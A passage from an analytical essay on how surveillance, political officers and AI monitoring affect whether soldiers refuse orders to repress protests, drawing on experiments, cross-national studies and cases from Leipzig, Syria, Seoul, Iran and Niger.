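Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible explanations. A march may need only enough people to send a message, so someone who expects a good turnout can stay at home and still benefit. A larger march may seem more likely to provoke a crackdown, as the students in the sample believed. And someone who marches partly to show friends how committed he is shows more commitment by joining a small march. Their evidence for these explanations is suggestive, and they don't claim that all protests work this way. They expect this pattern in long-running movements and in places that protect some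 rights, and the opposite pattern in single confrontations that end with the fall of a dictator or the defeat of the movement.

A study of Chilean student protests found that participation by peers increased a student's own participation. But peers who protest also pass on practical details and opinions about the cause, so the result doesn't show the effect of expected turnout alone.

### Strategic complements and substitutes

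Economists call people's choices strategic complements when each person has more reason to take part as more others do, and strategic substitutes when each has less. In the 100-soldier example, refusals are complements because refusing is safer for each soldier when more of the others refuse.

The main reason for substitution in Hong Kong applies only weakly to a soldier. A student who stays at home can leave the marching to others, but a soldier who obeys still has to shoot, even if others refuse. If he mainly wants to avoid shooting, the number of other refusers doesn't reduce his reason to refuse. If he mainly wants to stop the operation and believes enough others will refuse without him, he has less reason to take the risk.

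Officers can also make refusals substitutes. Trapp could spare a dozen men out of 500, but he could not have spared 300 and still carried out the order. Suppose a company of 100 needs 80 men for an operation. The captain gives the first 20 refusers guard duty, which costs each of them 10. If a 21st man refuses, the operation is at risk, so the captain court-martials five of the refusers at random, at a cost of 100 each. A refuser's expected penalty then becomes:

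100 × 5/n

The expected penalty is about 24 with 21 refusers and falls to 10 with 50. A soldier with an aversion of 15 would refuse if he were among the first 20, obey if he were anywhere from the 21st to the 33rd, and refuse again from the 34th onward. His refusal is therefore a substitute for other people's refusals over one range and a complement to them over another.

A force that tolerates a few refusals could therefore be harder to tip into mass refusal than one that punishes every refusal, because its most reluctant soldiers can easily be excused as long as not too many of them refuse. An assessor could not infer from a steady trickle of excused soldiers that a cascade was close.

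Soldiers are most likely to treat refusals as complements when they face a single, urgent order, when punishment is severe but only a limited number of them can be punished, and when they can see each other. Cantoni and colleagues expect complements among protesters under roughly the same conditions. Substitutes are more plausible in a long occupation or a series of unpleasant patrols, where soldiers can take turns avoiding the work.

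### Coordinating when a mistake is costly

People may fail to act together even when they would all do better by doing so. In an experiment published in 1990, the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil asked groups of 14 to 16 students to choose numbers from 1 to 7 without communicating. Everyone earned the most if all chose 7. But each player's pay depended on the lowest number in the group, and a player who chose a high number earned less if someone else chose a low one. By the tenth round, 72 percent were choosing 1, the safest option. Pairs who played repeatedly with the same partner usually managed to reach 7.

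This supports the idea that small groups of friends can coordinate when a battalion can't. But in the game, one cautious player could spoil the result for the whole group, whereas a refusal can succeed even if some soldiers don't join.

Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels published a closer test of global games in 2004. Players chose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it. In some sessions everyone saw the same information about the size of the risky payment, and in others each player had a slightly different private estimate. In both, players generally took the risk once the promised payment was high enough. They took it somewhat more readily when the information was public, but their behavior was not much harder to predict.

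These results support a limited version of the argument about isolation. Public information helps people take a joint risk, but people can also act on private impressions alone. The players risked only money, so the experiments cannot measure how much public knowledge would matter to someone who risked prison.

### When people think someone is watching

Supervision can increase obedience without any punishment. In another version of the Yale experiment, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Only nine of 40 men obeyed to the end, compared with 26 when he was present. Some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered without telling him, which a system that recorded every switch would have exposed. But giving orders by telephone also removed the pressure of facing a person, so the result doesn't show that recording alone would have made the men obey.

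In 2016, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reported an online experiment with about 250 Americans. She reminded some of them that the government could monitor their internet use, then asked all of them whether they would respond to a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes. Among people who thought surveillance was justified, those who had received the reminder were less willing to respond when they thought most others disagreed with them. If soldiers react similarly, monitoring could isolate them by silencing those who think they are in a minority. But the experiment measured willingness to respond to a hypothetical post, and its participants faced no specific threat.

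The Hong Kong surveys provide a more direct measure of hidden opinion. Cantoni and colleagues asked 790 students directly about sensitive views. They gave another 786 a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, not which ones. Researchers can estimate how many people hold a sensitive view by comparing these totals with those of a group whose list left out the sensitive statement. About 22 percent of students supported using violence to win political rights when asked directly, compared with about 39 percent in the list estimate. For Hong Kong independence, 47 percent expressed support when asked directly, and the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance.

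These students hid their views on one subject but not another, even though both views were hostile to the government. Soldiers might answer a survey honestly about pay and dishonestly about orders. The method could help an assessor measure the difference between what soldiers say and what they think, but it estimates only how many people hold a view, and soldiers may not trust it to hide their individual answers.

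Much of the recent research on surveillance and self-censorship is theoretical, including Daymude and colleagues' 2025 model. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney argues in his 2025 book on chilling effects that surveillance can make people conform as well as keep them quiet. This distinction matters in an army because a soldier who avoids political talk may still refuse an order, while one who has learned to do whatever looks normal probably won't. Neither work shows which effect monitoring would have on soldiers in a barracks.

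### From volunteers to armed units

Milgram's result is the best experimental evidence that visible refusal spreads under authority, but the effect would probably differ in size in an army. His participants would never see the experimenter again and could leave without losing their jobs, whereas the policemen at Józefów had to live with their comrades afterwards. Obedient strangers barely influenced Milgram's participants, but at least one policeman remembered fearing his comrades' contempt. Comradeship could therefore strengthen obedience when nearly everyone obeys and strengthen refusal once respected comrades refuse.

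Students in the Hong Kong experiment learned how many people planned to march, not how many were already marching. The result therefore applies less to soldiers in the same truck, who can see each other, than to soldiers who hear a rumor that comrades in another truck will refuse. The rumor might encourage them to refuse too, or it might make them think others will take the risk for them. An assessor shouldn't assume that telling soldiers "most of you object" would start a cascade, or that blocking the message prevented one.

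Stated intentions also predict behavior poorly. All 40 people whom Milgram asked to predict their own behavior said they would stop before 450 volts, but only 35 percent of the men working alone did. In Hong Kong, about 17 percent of students planned to march and 3 percent went. If soldiers similarly overestimate their courage, a confidential survey would exaggerate how many would refuse, even if every soldier answered sincerely. But soldiers in a monitored force have reason to hide their objections, which could make the survey underestimate refusals instead. Adjusting the results by a fixed percentage would therefore not correct the bias.

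## Checking the theory against monitored armies and police forces

Experiments on volunteers can't show how armed men behave after years of surveillance by a security service. Political scientists have compared many dictatorships to see whether monitoring keeps armies loyal, but they have nearly always studied coups or protests rather than refusal to obey orders. A few crises since 1989 show more directly what monitored soldiers did when given an order many of them disliked.

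### What political officers prevent

Dictators have often placed loyalists inside military units to watch soldiers and report signs of disloyalty. The best known of these political officers are the Soviet commissars, but non-communist dictatorships have used them too. Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, compared dictatorships between 1950 and 2010 and found strong evidence that political officers prevented coup attempts. But they did little to defeat coups that had already begun.

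Matthews attributes both results to how these systems work. A political officer lives with one unit and reports upward, often through the ruling party, so he is well placed to notice a conspiracy. But political officers are spread across the army and have no armed force of their own, so they can do little to stop a plot they miss. Presidential guards and other rival forces can fight plotters but are worse at discovering them beforehand. Mozambique introduced political officers in 1978, three years after a failed coup, and then went more than 40 years without another attempt despite a long civil war.

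Removal, deterrence and isolation could each produce this result. Suppose that 100 years of dictatorship without political officers bring ten coup attempts, and 100 years with them bring three. If the system works by removal, officers still form ten plots, but the regime arrests the plotters in seven. If it works by deterrence, only three groups dare to plot. If it works by isolation, as many officers want a coup as before, but most never find out about each other. A list of coup attempts would include three in every case. Matthews describes political officers both as informers whose reports lead to pre-emptive action and as a deterrent. Counting arrests would not settle the question either, because dictators sometimes invent plots to justify purges.

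Strong ruling parties may also explain some of the low coup risk credited to political officers. A dictator who can find a trusted loyalist for every unit probably has a strong party, and earlier research attributes low coup risk to such parties.

Applying the result to refusal is harder still. Plotters have to recruit each other and agree on a plan, which a political officer can report, but two soldiers who refuse to leave the truck may have planned nothing. The finding that political officers can't stop a coup under way may therefore be a better guide to refusal than the finding that they prevent coups. On the other hand, a political officer riding in the truck would see who refused first, and a state needs that information if it wants to punish soldiers in the order they refused.

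### Longer rule at the same risk

Looking at rulers who did not design their own controls reduces the problem of credit. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) covers every dictatorship that depended on a great power between 1946 and 2010. Support from the United States, France or Britain was not associated with a regime's survival, while Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse. Casey argues that the Soviet Union imposed highly effective methods of preventing coups on its clients, and that the Western powers did not.

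But the Soviet Union chose its clients and gave them surveillance as part of a package of measures, so the comparison doesn't show how much surveillance contributed. The protection against coups also didn't save these regimes from mass protests. Several of the East European clients fell within a few months in 1989, though not to coups by their own officers.

Albrecht is more sceptical even about coups in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Sophisticated protection ended runs of repeated coups and gave rulers more time in office, but their risk of falling to a coup at some point during that time remained constant. Attempts tended to come just after a change of ruler or when a ruler had stayed so long that he looked like a lame duck.

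Matthews and Albrecht could both be right. Suppose protection cuts a ruler's annual risk of a coup from 4 percent to 2 percent, and he stays in power for 20 years instead of ten. His risk over his whole time in office is about a third in both cases. A government could therefore truthfully cite many quiet years under a monitoring system and still be as likely as before to lose control of its army eventually. Albrecht also found that coups succeeded more often when the central military leadership supported them, and a system that watches junior officers may not cover the generals.

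### Fewer protests and hand-picked commanders

Choulis (2021), in *The Shield & Sword of the State?*, found that secret police who watch the whole population reduced the probability of a coup attempt in autocracies. He argues that they weaken the ties between soldiers and society by identifying and punishing dissidents. Those ties probably also affect whether soldiers refuse orders, since imprisoned dissidents can't appeal to soldiers the way Khomeini did when he told them the demonstrators were their brothers.

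In *Preventing Dissent*, Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024) examined protests in 111 non-democratic countries from 1962 to 2010. Countries had less protest when they had secret police, and the difference was larger than the fall in protest in Poland when it gained independence from Soviet control. They suggest that arrests based on good intelligence and fear of detection both contribute, but the data don't separate the two. The estimate was less precise when they compared years within a single regime. They also mention research in which secret police provoked dissent. In communist Poland, communities more exposed to secret police officers were more likely to protest.

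If secret police reduce protest, they also reduce how often soldiers are ordered to shoot protesters. If a regime faces one large uprising in 30 years rather than five uprisings, its soldiers have fewer occasions to refuse, so the record will probably contain fewer refusals even if their thresholds for refusing are unchanged. Most dictatorships have hardly any record to examine. According to *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022), major nonviolent uprisings occur in less than 4 percent of years under autocratic rule, and nearly 60 percent of autocratic regimes have never faced one.

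Some rulers fill the top of their security forces with relatives, members of their own ethnic group and others with personal ties to them. Chin and colleagues argue that such forces deter uprisings and are more willing to repress those that occur, because their commanders would lose a great deal under a new government. After the 1991 uprisings, Saddam Hussein created the Special Republican Guard under his son Qusay and recruited it from loyal tribes and his home region. Its members had reasons to defend him whether or not anyone was watching them.

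Common knowledge can help a ruler. Chin and colleagues point out that if every unit knows that some units are loyal, and knows that the others know it, plotters can't count on the whole army joining them. Similarly, a reluctant soldier who knows that a few thousand men will certainly obey the ruler needs more comrades on his side before refusing looks safe. An assessor who finds an obedient army under heavy surveillance therefore has to ask who commands it and what those commanders would lose if the government fell.

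### Five forces under pressure

The statistics leave out what soldiers knew about each other, so individual cases have to supply it. The table compares five.

| Case | Who watched the force | What the state punished | What soldiers knew of each other | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, October 1989 | The Stasi and political officers | Refusal, with military prison or a ruined career | They had all heard a public appeal for calm | Commanders held back and the march went ahead |
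| Syria, late 2024 | Several intelligence agencies | Refusal and desertion | They saw one city after another fall | The army dissolved within two weeks |
| South Korea, December 2024 | A counterintelligence command | Disobedience, though nobody had time to enforce this | Probably little about other units | Officers stalled until parliament voted |
| Iran, from January 2026 | The Guards' internal security body | Refusal, reportedly with death in one case | Probably little beyond their own units | The forces fired, with scattered refusals |
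| Niger, August 2026 | Unclear, but the Presidential Guard acted as a counterweight | Mutiny, with arrests on live television | Many had served together at the front | Loyalists and Russian troops defeated the mutiny |

In all these cases, the loyalty of the forces came into question in public. An army in which monitoring kept everyone quiet would not appear in the table, so the cases are better evidence of how monitoring fails than of how often it works.

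### Leipzig and Syria

On the evening of 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig to demand reform. The East German authorities had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers, secret policemen and members of the factory militias. Few states have watched their own forces so closely. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had one department that ran informers in the army and another that watched the regular police. A conscript who refused an order risked being sent to the feared military prison at Schwedt.

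Three days earlier, the local newspaper had printed a letter in which a militia commander threatened to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. But on the day of the march, the city's loudspeakers broadcast an appeal for peaceful dialogue from six well-known citizens, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three local party secretaries. A policeman who heard it learned that part of the local leadership did not want a battle, and he knew that the men beside him had heard it too.

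The district's acting party leader, Helmut Hackenberg, saw the size of the crowd and told his forces to hold back. Some militiamen had already stayed away, but the forces in the streets never received an order to attack, so Leipzig is weak evidence for a refusal cascade. It is closer to Dragu and Lupu's logic of expectations, in which a leader who doubts that his agents will obey, or that they can succeed, doesn't give the order. It isn't clear how much Hackenberg held back because he doubted his men and how much because the marchers outnumbered them by nearly nine to one. Better informers might have told him which of his men were wavering, but his forces would still have been outnumbered.

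Syria's army collapsed in 2024 after years in which many soldiers unwilling to obey had, in effect, been removed. When Bashar al-Assad's government ordered soldiers to fire on protesters in 2011, those who refused risked execution, and tens of thousands deserted or joined the rebels during the war that followed. The soldiers serving in 2024 had either stayed through this period or entered the army later, and several intelligence agencies watched them.

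Syrian rebels launched an offensive on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December. Many government soldiers took off their uniforms and went home. Some units withdrew under orders, so not every abandoned post was a refusal. The soldiers also faced an armed enemy, and Dahl and colleagues found that desertion is more likely in violent campaigns. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether the same men would have shot unarmed demonstrators.

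The collapse of Assad's army in 2024 shows how quickly expectations can change. Soldiers were badly paid, and the foreign allies who had rescued the regime before gave it much less help this time. A soldier in Homs didn't need to know what his comrades privately thought, because he could see that the units defending Aleppo and Hama had gone. On 4 December Assad raised the pay of career soldiers by half, which also showed them how worried he was. By then the intelligence agencies' files were becoming less of a threat, because soldiers had less and less reason to expect the agencies to survive.

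### Iran's forces open fire

Iran's security forces obeyed orders to suppress protests in January 2026. The protests, over inflation and the falling currency, had begun in Tehran on 28 December and reached all 31 provinces by the third week, according to Long War Journal's *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran's nationwide movement defies containment* (2026). The regime relied mainly on the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which exists to protect it and is separate from the regular army, and on the Corps' militia, the Basij. A member of the Guards said in Ynetnews' *Cracks behind the uniforms* that there had been shoot-to-kill orders. Some human rights organizations estimate that more than 30,000 people were killed in two days, but nobody has independently confirmed that figure.

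Monitoring may have contributed to this obedience, but the choice of units did too. Ynetnews reports that elite Guards units, whose members typically receive large salaries and benefits, are mainly responsible for suppressing serious protests. The regular army secured sensitive sites, which freed the Guards to confront the crowds. Many of the most reluctant men may therefore never have received an order to shoot.

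Unconfirmed reports say that the Guards' Intelligence Protection Organization, which watches the Guards themselves, also sent commanders secret directives threatening anyone who refused an order with immediate arrest and a special military court. The Media Line's *'We Were Not Supposed To Kill People'*, a summary from the article's original publisher, calls these reports unconfirmed too.

There is better evidence for a public warning. The Guards' separate Intelligence Organization published a statement that threatened trial and "decisive action" for disobedience or desertion in the armed forces. According to The Algemeiner's *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat*, that passage later disappeared. Janatan Sayeh, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thought the authorities were probably worried about causing a panic.

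Sayeh's explanation makes sense because soldiers can infer from a public warning against disobedience that their superiors fear it. Suppose a Guardsman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that his comrades would refuse with him. He also believes there is a 60 percent chance that the authorities would issue such a warning if his comrades would refuse, and a 10 percent chance if they would not. After reading the warning, he should raise his estimate to 60 percent. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 100 and five punishments, a soldier with an aversion of 50 needed to be 53 percent sure that his comrades would refuse, so the warning alone could lead him to refuse.

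But it also makes the punishment seem worse. If he now expects a penalty of 200, he needs to be 79 percent sure, and he obeys. Whether a warning helps the ruler depends on which change is larger, and the ruler can't observe either. Deleting the passage would not make soldiers forget it, but those who had read it could no longer assume that everyone else would read it.

The reported death sentence of Javid Khales had the same double effect. Fox News, relying on one organization, the Iran Human Rights Society, reported that a court had sentenced the young soldier to death for refusing to fire on protesters. The US State Department condemned the sentence in a Persian-language post but cited only "reports", as quoted in Iran International's *US condemns death sentence for Iranian soldier who refused to fire* (2026). An Iranian soldier who read the post would have learned that he could be executed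 for refusing and also that someone had refused.

Claims about large numbers of hidden sympathizers did not help the protesters. Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last Shah, had said that 50,000 military and security personnel had declared their loyalty to him, and some of his advisers put the number at 100,000. After the killings, critics asked where these men had been. The numbers may have been false. But even 50,000 sincere pledges would have equaled only about 5 percent of the combined membership of the Guards, estimated at 290,000, and the Basij, estimated at up to 700,000. If all 50,000 had belonged to those two forces and been spread randomly across them, about 60 percent of ten-man squads would have contained none of them, and only about 9 percent two or more. A man who pledged privately would also have had no way to recognize the others.

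Two senior defectors later told the German broadcaster DW how closely Iran controls its elite officers. DW's investigation appears in Fakti's *The Ayatollahs People*. One defector, a special forces commander whom DW calls Omid, said the authorities kept officers' passports, decided which schools their children could attend and vetted their future wives. Officers lived in separate compounds with their own mosques and hospitals, and private satellite dishes were forbidden there. Saeed Golkar, a political scientist who studies Iran's security apparatus, told DW that this separation makes peer pressure and indoctrination more effective and the men less likely to resist using force against other Iranians.

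This is a broader kind of isolation than preventing soldiers from discussing an order. The officers in a compound can talk to each other, but they hear little from anyone who might object to the killing, and each depends on the state for his home. La Opinión's *Irán* (2026), a Spanish version of the investigation, reports that DW checked documents and photographs over several months and confirmed both men's identities. Iran's embassy in Berlin rejected the allegations. DW could not verify Omid's claim that he had never shot at protesters, and the two men, who eventually left, may not be typical of those who stayed.

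Since then, the forces have come under much greater strain. Early in 2026, a military analyst in Tehran told Ynetnews that foreign intervention could quickly weaken their cohesion. American and Israeli strikes then killed many of the country's military and political leaders, yet in October DW described the forces as deeply loyal. *Iran's hidden web of military agencies* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Standard, reported that the Guards were still firing thousands of missiles and drones in late October, when mediators were presenting a deal to end the war. The foreign attack may have given soldiers a reason to stay that was unrelated to monitoring.

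Miller (2026) claimed in November that Iran's authorities had put 60,000 security personnel in Tehran on full alert for fear of another uprising. The claim comes from an opposition-aligned news site and remains unconfirmed.

### A mutiny from the front in Niger

The soldiers who rebelled in Niger had a visible grievance. The country's military rulers had seized power in 2023 promising to defeat jihadist groups, but attacks on the army increased. One reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers about a week before the mutiny. On the night of 28 August 2026, young soldiers began fighting in the capital, Niamey. allAfrica's *Niger* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report, says that they tried to seize the presidential palace and state television before digging in at the airport's military base. Trying to seize the palace and state television made the mutiny something like an attempted coup.

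Outsiders know little about how Niger's government watched its ordinary units. It relied mainly on the Presidential Guard for protection. The ruler, Abdourahamane Tiani, had led the guard for twelve years, and it received the best equipment and the safest postings. The mutineers outnumbered the guardsmen sent against them, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026). A European diplomat told the agency that the mutineers were trying to rally soldiers stationed outside the city. They held out for hours, until Russia's Africa Corps intervened on the ground and from the air.

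The Africa Corps has only 200 to 300 personnel in Niger, but a Russian soldier there has little reason to care how many Nigerien soldiers refuse orders. A ruler who can call on even a few hundred foreigners has some forces to whom a refusal cascade in his own army won't spread. Protesters in Iran said that the authorities there had also brought in foreigners, from Iraqi militias.

The mutiny also shows the limits of removing soldiers. According to an October analysis on allAfrica (2026), a purge works against conspirators whom the government can name, but the government can't dismiss a whole battalion that is holding the front line. Niger's front-line units may have been like the 100 soldiers at a low hit rate, with so many men ready to act that finding the angriest would have achieved little.

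State television showed the arrest of dozens of young soldiers live, so the whole army could see what happened to mutineers. On 7 September a second Radio France Internationale report on allAfrica said arrests were continuing and the authorities were saying nothing about the prisoners' fate. Tiani replaced his chief of staff four days later. The researcher Alex Thurston reads Tiani's fairly cautious response as a sign that he doesn't want to look afraid, the same concern Sayeh saw behind the deleted Iranian warning. In November allAfrica reported that a former defence minister, arrested three days after the mutiny, had spent more than two months in custody without seeing a judge.

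### Quiet refusal in Seoul and Tehran

South Korean officers blocked an order without mutinying. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers were gathering to overturn it. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak did not do so, and Yoon denied giving the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had received a similar order from his own commander and had told the troops following him to wait on the far side of a bridge. Another officer delayed the special forces' helicopters by withholding permission to enter Seoul's airspace.

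The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 against martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who resisted and the passive way soldiers and police carried out their duties. The crisis led to proposals for a clearer legal right to refuse unlawful orders.

Yoon's plan relied on the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the agency that monitored South Korea's armed forces, to arrest politicians. But according to testimony, military lawyers objected to an order to seize equipment from the election commission, and agents sent there waited nearby instead of going in. A ruler can use a monitoring agency against reluctant soldiers only if the agency's staff are less reluctant than the soldiers.

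These officers probably did not set off a refusal cascade. Few of them can have known at the time that others were stalling, and each seems to have reacted separately to an order that looked unlawful, like the people in Weber's example who all open umbrellas when it rains. Removing the boldest officers beforehand would therefore probably not have stopped the others from stalling.

Quiet refusal worked in Seoul because the order had to pass through several people before a deadline. If an order needs five officers in a row to act promptly, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is only about 33 percent, even if none of them refuses openly or knows what the others are doing. With a week to spare, the president could have replaced the slow officers.

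The quiet refusal in Iran had no such effect. The member of the Guards who described the shoot-to-kill orders said through an intermediary that he had not reported for work since 18 January, citing severe depression and medical treatment. His account suggests that he may really have been ill and that he also didn't want to go back. His comrades may have thought he was only ill, in which case his absence did nothing to lower their thresholds. Even if one in 20 members of the Guards and Basij had done the same, the authorities would still have had more than 900,000 people to call on. The killing had also already taken place by the time he stopped reporting for work.

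Harsh rules against open refusal probably push people toward excuses of this kind. Under the reported directives, a Guardsman who told his commander he would not shoot would face a military court, while a medical certificate might excuse him from the same operation without an accusation. A monitoring system would have to distinguish faked illness from the real distress that follows a massacre, and it would have few confirmed cases for estimating how often either occurs.

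The authorities can instead take the excuses away. Aslani (2026), in *Iran Regime Puts 51,000 Security Forces on Alert*, claimed in September that Iran had cancelled leave for security personnel in Tehran. This claim also comes from the opposition-aligned site and is unconfirmed. If it is true, a man who does not want to shoot can no longer take leave to avoid it. He has to convince a doctor to excuse him, aim to miss, or refuse in front of his unit.

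## Judging what AI adds to informers and political officers

Governments used political officers and informers to watch their soldiers long before they had software. These monitors cost money, miss a great deal, and may come to sympathize with the soldiers they watch. Software can cover more soldiers for less money, work faster, keep records for years, draw conclusions from ordinary messages, and reduce the number of human monitors. Some of these changes probably help rulers less than they would expect.

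### Coverage and cost

Suppose each of the 500 soldiers in a battalion sends 40 messages a day. Reading one day's messages at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours. The battalion would need seven full-time readers, and an army of 200,000 would need 2,800.

Software removes most of the labor of searching communications for dissent. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that language models could learn from a few examples to identify political dissent in large amounts of data, work that had previously taken millions of analysts. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese platforms WeChat, Weibo and Douyin have since adopted AI tools that scan text, photos and videos in real time, because they had too many users for manual review.

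Wider coverage helps removal because the security service no longer has to guess which units to look at, but it may help isolation more. If software on soldiers' phones raised from 2 to 20 percent the chance that a conversation about refusing reaches the security service, a soldier who sounded out five squadmates would face about a 67 percent risk of detection instead of 10 percent, and he might not dare to ask even his friends.

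But phone software covers only what soldiers do with their phones. Men who share a room can talk without them, and an informer in the next bunk will hear what the software misses. A ruler who replaced his informers with software would lose coverage where a small group can most easily agree to refuse orders.

A ruler who replaces informers with software might also make soldiers trust each other more. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, argues that digital and in-person surveillance both deter people from civic participation, but that digital surveillance damages trust less because no human agent intrudes on anyone's private life. A survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities supported this. Students are a poor stand-in for soldiers, but if the result holds for soldiers too, software could keep a battalion from organizing while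 making it easier for roommates to do so.

### Speed and records

Faster detection strengthens deterrence, because it leaves refusers less time to gain safety in numbers. A commander who learns within seconds that two men have stayed in the truck can detain two men instead of seventy, if he has somebody willing to detain them. He can also isolate the refusers by sending the next truck by another route before its passengers hear of the refusal. The Carnegie Endowment describes a similar shift in Chinese censorship, from deleting material after it is posted to suppressing it in advance.

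Lasting records weaken safety in numbers. The state in the 100-soldier example can punish five people, but that may be its limit at any one time. If a record of who refused lets it punish five people a month for a year, it can punish 60. At a hit rate of 0.96, refusal would then stop at five soldiers instead of 96, because the sixth refuser would run the same risk as the first. A recording of the signing would also defeat a round robin, which is meant to hide who signed first.

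The threat of later punishment works only if soldiers expect the government to survive the year and still want to punish them. In the meantime, the government has to live with dozens of armed men who expect to be punished.

Records also accumulate mistakes. If a monthly review wrongly flags one loyal soldier in 100, and the mistakes are independent, after five years it will have flagged about 45 percent of loyal soldiers at least once.

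### Learning from people who hide their opinions

AI analysis of ordinary messages is meant to help remove potential first refusers who have never said anything disloyal, by finding patterns that a human reader would miss. To learn these patterns, the software needs examples of what disloyal people write, but preference falsification makes those examples scarce and misleading.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem". The more a state represses people, the less they reveal and the less its AI can learn from them. Using an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data, he found that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. In a crisis, when a ruler most needs the system to work, people presumably start saying things they had previously kept out of the data.

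The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) describes an earlier version of Yang's study in more detail in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. Training on more of this censored data improved accuracy very little. Adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, which was not censored, improved it significantly, because those posts contained the sort of language Weibo users avoided.

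An army has no obvious equivalent of Twitter. Deserters and exiles may write freely, but they differ from the soldiers who stayed. Censorship also affects general-purpose language tools through their training data. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared tools trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, with tools trained on the Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets associated concepts such as democracy and collective action with very different adjectives.

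Falsified data can also make a bad system look good. Suppose a force contains 200 potential first refusers, of whom 20 are careless in their messages and 180 are careful. The security service has caught only careless ones, so it trains and tests its software on people like them. The software finds 19 of the 20, and the service reports a hit rate of 95 percent. But the software finds none of the careful ones, so its true hit rate is 9.5 percent. An assessor who sees a high hit rate should ask how the service learned who the disloyal soldiers were.

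Yang's research is about censoring posts, not predicting refusal, and a security service has other information, such as location records and personnel files, that soldiers may find harder to falsify. But the research does suggest that removal and isolation conflict, because when isolation works and soldiers stop talking, the software loses the data it needs for removal.

### Replacing the monitors

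Monitors can refuse too, as counterintelligence agents did in Seoul. A report about two reluctant soldiers can be held back on its way up the chain of command, just as an order can on its way down. If the report has to pass through five people who each have an 80 percent chance of passing it on, and software that always does so replaces three of them, its chance of reaching the commander rises from about 33 to 64 percent. This strengthens removal and deterrence, since a soldier can no longer count on a friendly sergeant to withhold the report.

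Some evidence suggests that AI reduces the number of people a state needs. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and that a larger share of their recruits had desk jobs. But desk officers still have to decide what to do about an alert, and somebody has to make the arrest. Having fewer monitors also makes each one more important, because a sympathetic technician might be able to disable the whole system, whereas a sympathetic political officer can protect one company.

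A state can also use software to watch the people who do its monitoring. In China, grid workers keep an eye on households and mediate conflicts. Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2026) describes research that used 51,611 government procurement contracts to study how Chinese cities watch these workers. The workers must carry smartphones that track their movements, and must upload live photos to prove that they are on patrol. The researchers call this a "Two-Layer Panopticon", in which the state watches both citizens and the agents who watch them. They argue that each layer can reduce protest and that the two may reinforce each other.

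### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise, at least in the short run, but doubt that it can predict who will cause trouble. They mainly argue that any predictive system needs a cut-off, a level of risk above which the state treats someone as a threat. A low cut-off catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, which wastes officials' time and creates grievances, while a high one spares more innocent people but misses more real threats. Better software reduces the number of mistakes, but the ruler still has to trade one kind off against the other.

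AI monitoring produces many false alarms because real threats are rare. In one example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten and wrongly flags about 10,000 others, so only about one alert in 1,000 is correct. The state harms thousands of innocent people if it acts on every alert, but it loses the speed that made AI attractive if it has humans check them first.

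This argument is weaker when many soldiers object to their orders. In a force of 10,000 with 200 potential first refusers, the same system would correctly flag 198 people and wrongly flag 98, so about two alerts in three would be right. With 20 potential first refusers, only about one alert in six would be right. But Yang's findings make 99 percent accuracy hard to believe for either force.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two reasons why more data and computing power won't solve the problem. First, people adapt, so a signal becomes less useful once the authorities start relying on it. Citizens use coded language, leave their phones at home or move into private channels. Soldiers have fewer of these options because the army controls where they live and work, but they can still say nothing. Second, officials distort the data. Local officials hide incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate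 threats when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell the software overstate its reliability. A battalion commander who has to report how many of his men the system flagged has similar reasons to adjust the number, though political officers' reports already had this problem.

They also argue that rulers swing between strictness and leniency, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash" (the threshold is the system's cut-off, not a person's). Their main example is China's Health Code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic and could confine them to their homes. It wrongly coded some people red, and in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them traveling to a protest. After demonstrations in several cities that November, Beijing abruptly loosened its rules on 7 December.

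The example shows that rigid automated control can make people angry, but it is weak evidence about predictive AI. Three years of lockdowns and economic strain would have angered people no matter what software enforced the rules.

### When the state punishes obedient soldiers too

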